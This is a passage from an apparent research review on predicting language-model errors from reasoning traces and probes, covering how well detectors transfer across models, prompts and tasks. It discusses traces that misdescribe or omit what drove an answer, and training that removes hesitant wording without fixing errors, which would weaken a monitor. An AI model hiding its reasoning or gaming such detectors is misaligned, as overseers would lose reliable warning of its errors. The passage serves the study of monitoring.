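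### Predicting errors from an inaccurate record

The giraffe trace is misleading about why the estimate changed, but it still shows the estimate falling until it passes the threshold. A detector could use that pattern as a warning without relying on the trace's statements about honesty.

The main reply to the evidence on omissions is that a detector can predict wrong answers from features of the text that tend to accompany errors, whether or not those features describe what caused the answer. Grünefeld and colleagues, for example, put "reasoning" in quotation marks, but their uncertainty profiles still predicted errors on school mathematics problems. Arcuschin and colleagues also accept that traces can help in assessing answers, even though the traces don't fully describe how a model reached them.

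The reply is convincing as long as the relationship between the text and the errors stays the same. But if wrong answers merely tend to come with hesitant wording, a developer could train away the hesitation without fixing the errors. A step checker is less vulnerable to this, because "a quarter of 8 is 3" is false however it is worded, but it can still predict wrong answers only as well as invalid steps do.

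*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that this link can weaken on harder problems. It trained models only on valid traces and tested them on artificial school mathematics problems of increasing depth. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers at depth 15, 7.5% at depth 20 and 31.6% at depth 23. If a perfect step checker were scored against the answer label, its flags on almost a third of the correct answers at depth 23 would count as false alarms.

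### What happens when the writing changes

Long traces indicate different things in models with different training. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by trace length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% on fairly short traces and fell to 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was still 84.4% in the longest group, only a few points below its peak. A rule that flags very long traces as risky would work well for DeepSeek-R1 but raise mostly false alarms for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

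A detector's ranking of answers may transfer to a new model better than its threshold does. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to one model family and applied it to another. In five of six transfers, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, compared with 0.819 to 0.870 within a family. But the calibration error for Olmo-3 was 0.343 when the combination was fitted to Gemma-3, compared with 0.097 when it was fitted to Olmo-3 itself. One of the six signals was agreement among answers, so the good rankings do not show that signals from the trace transfer well on their own.

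Prompting can have a similar effect. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, step-by-step prompts lowered many AUROCs and made detectors' confidence less reliable in most settings. For wrong answers, two scores based on internal states shifted towards the values that normally indicate a correct answer. An operator who had set a threshold using direct answers would therefore miss more errors after switching to step-by-step prompts.

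Prompts can also change what a trace discloses. Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. This narrowed the gap between how often traces disclosed influences from tool results and from user messages for seven of the 15 models, but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because traces omitted more influences from the user's message.

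A new task can disrupt a probe as much as a new style can. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's program was correct, then tested them on another programming language. The average AUROC of a probe on the model's own output fell from 0.895 to 0.795 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.864 to 0.673 for GPT-OSS-20B. In the new language, the trained methods beat plain confidence by only about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and not at all for GPT-OSS-20B.

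Most of these comparisons change several things at once, including the model, the questions and how often the answers are right. Braun and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the writing by adding uninformative text to traces while keeping the answers fixed. Their measure of doubt changed modestly and then levelled off, which is encouraging, but padding changes only the length of a trace. A stronger test would train one model to write in both a confident and a hesitant style, keep only the questions it answers the same way in both, and run the same detector on both sets of traces.
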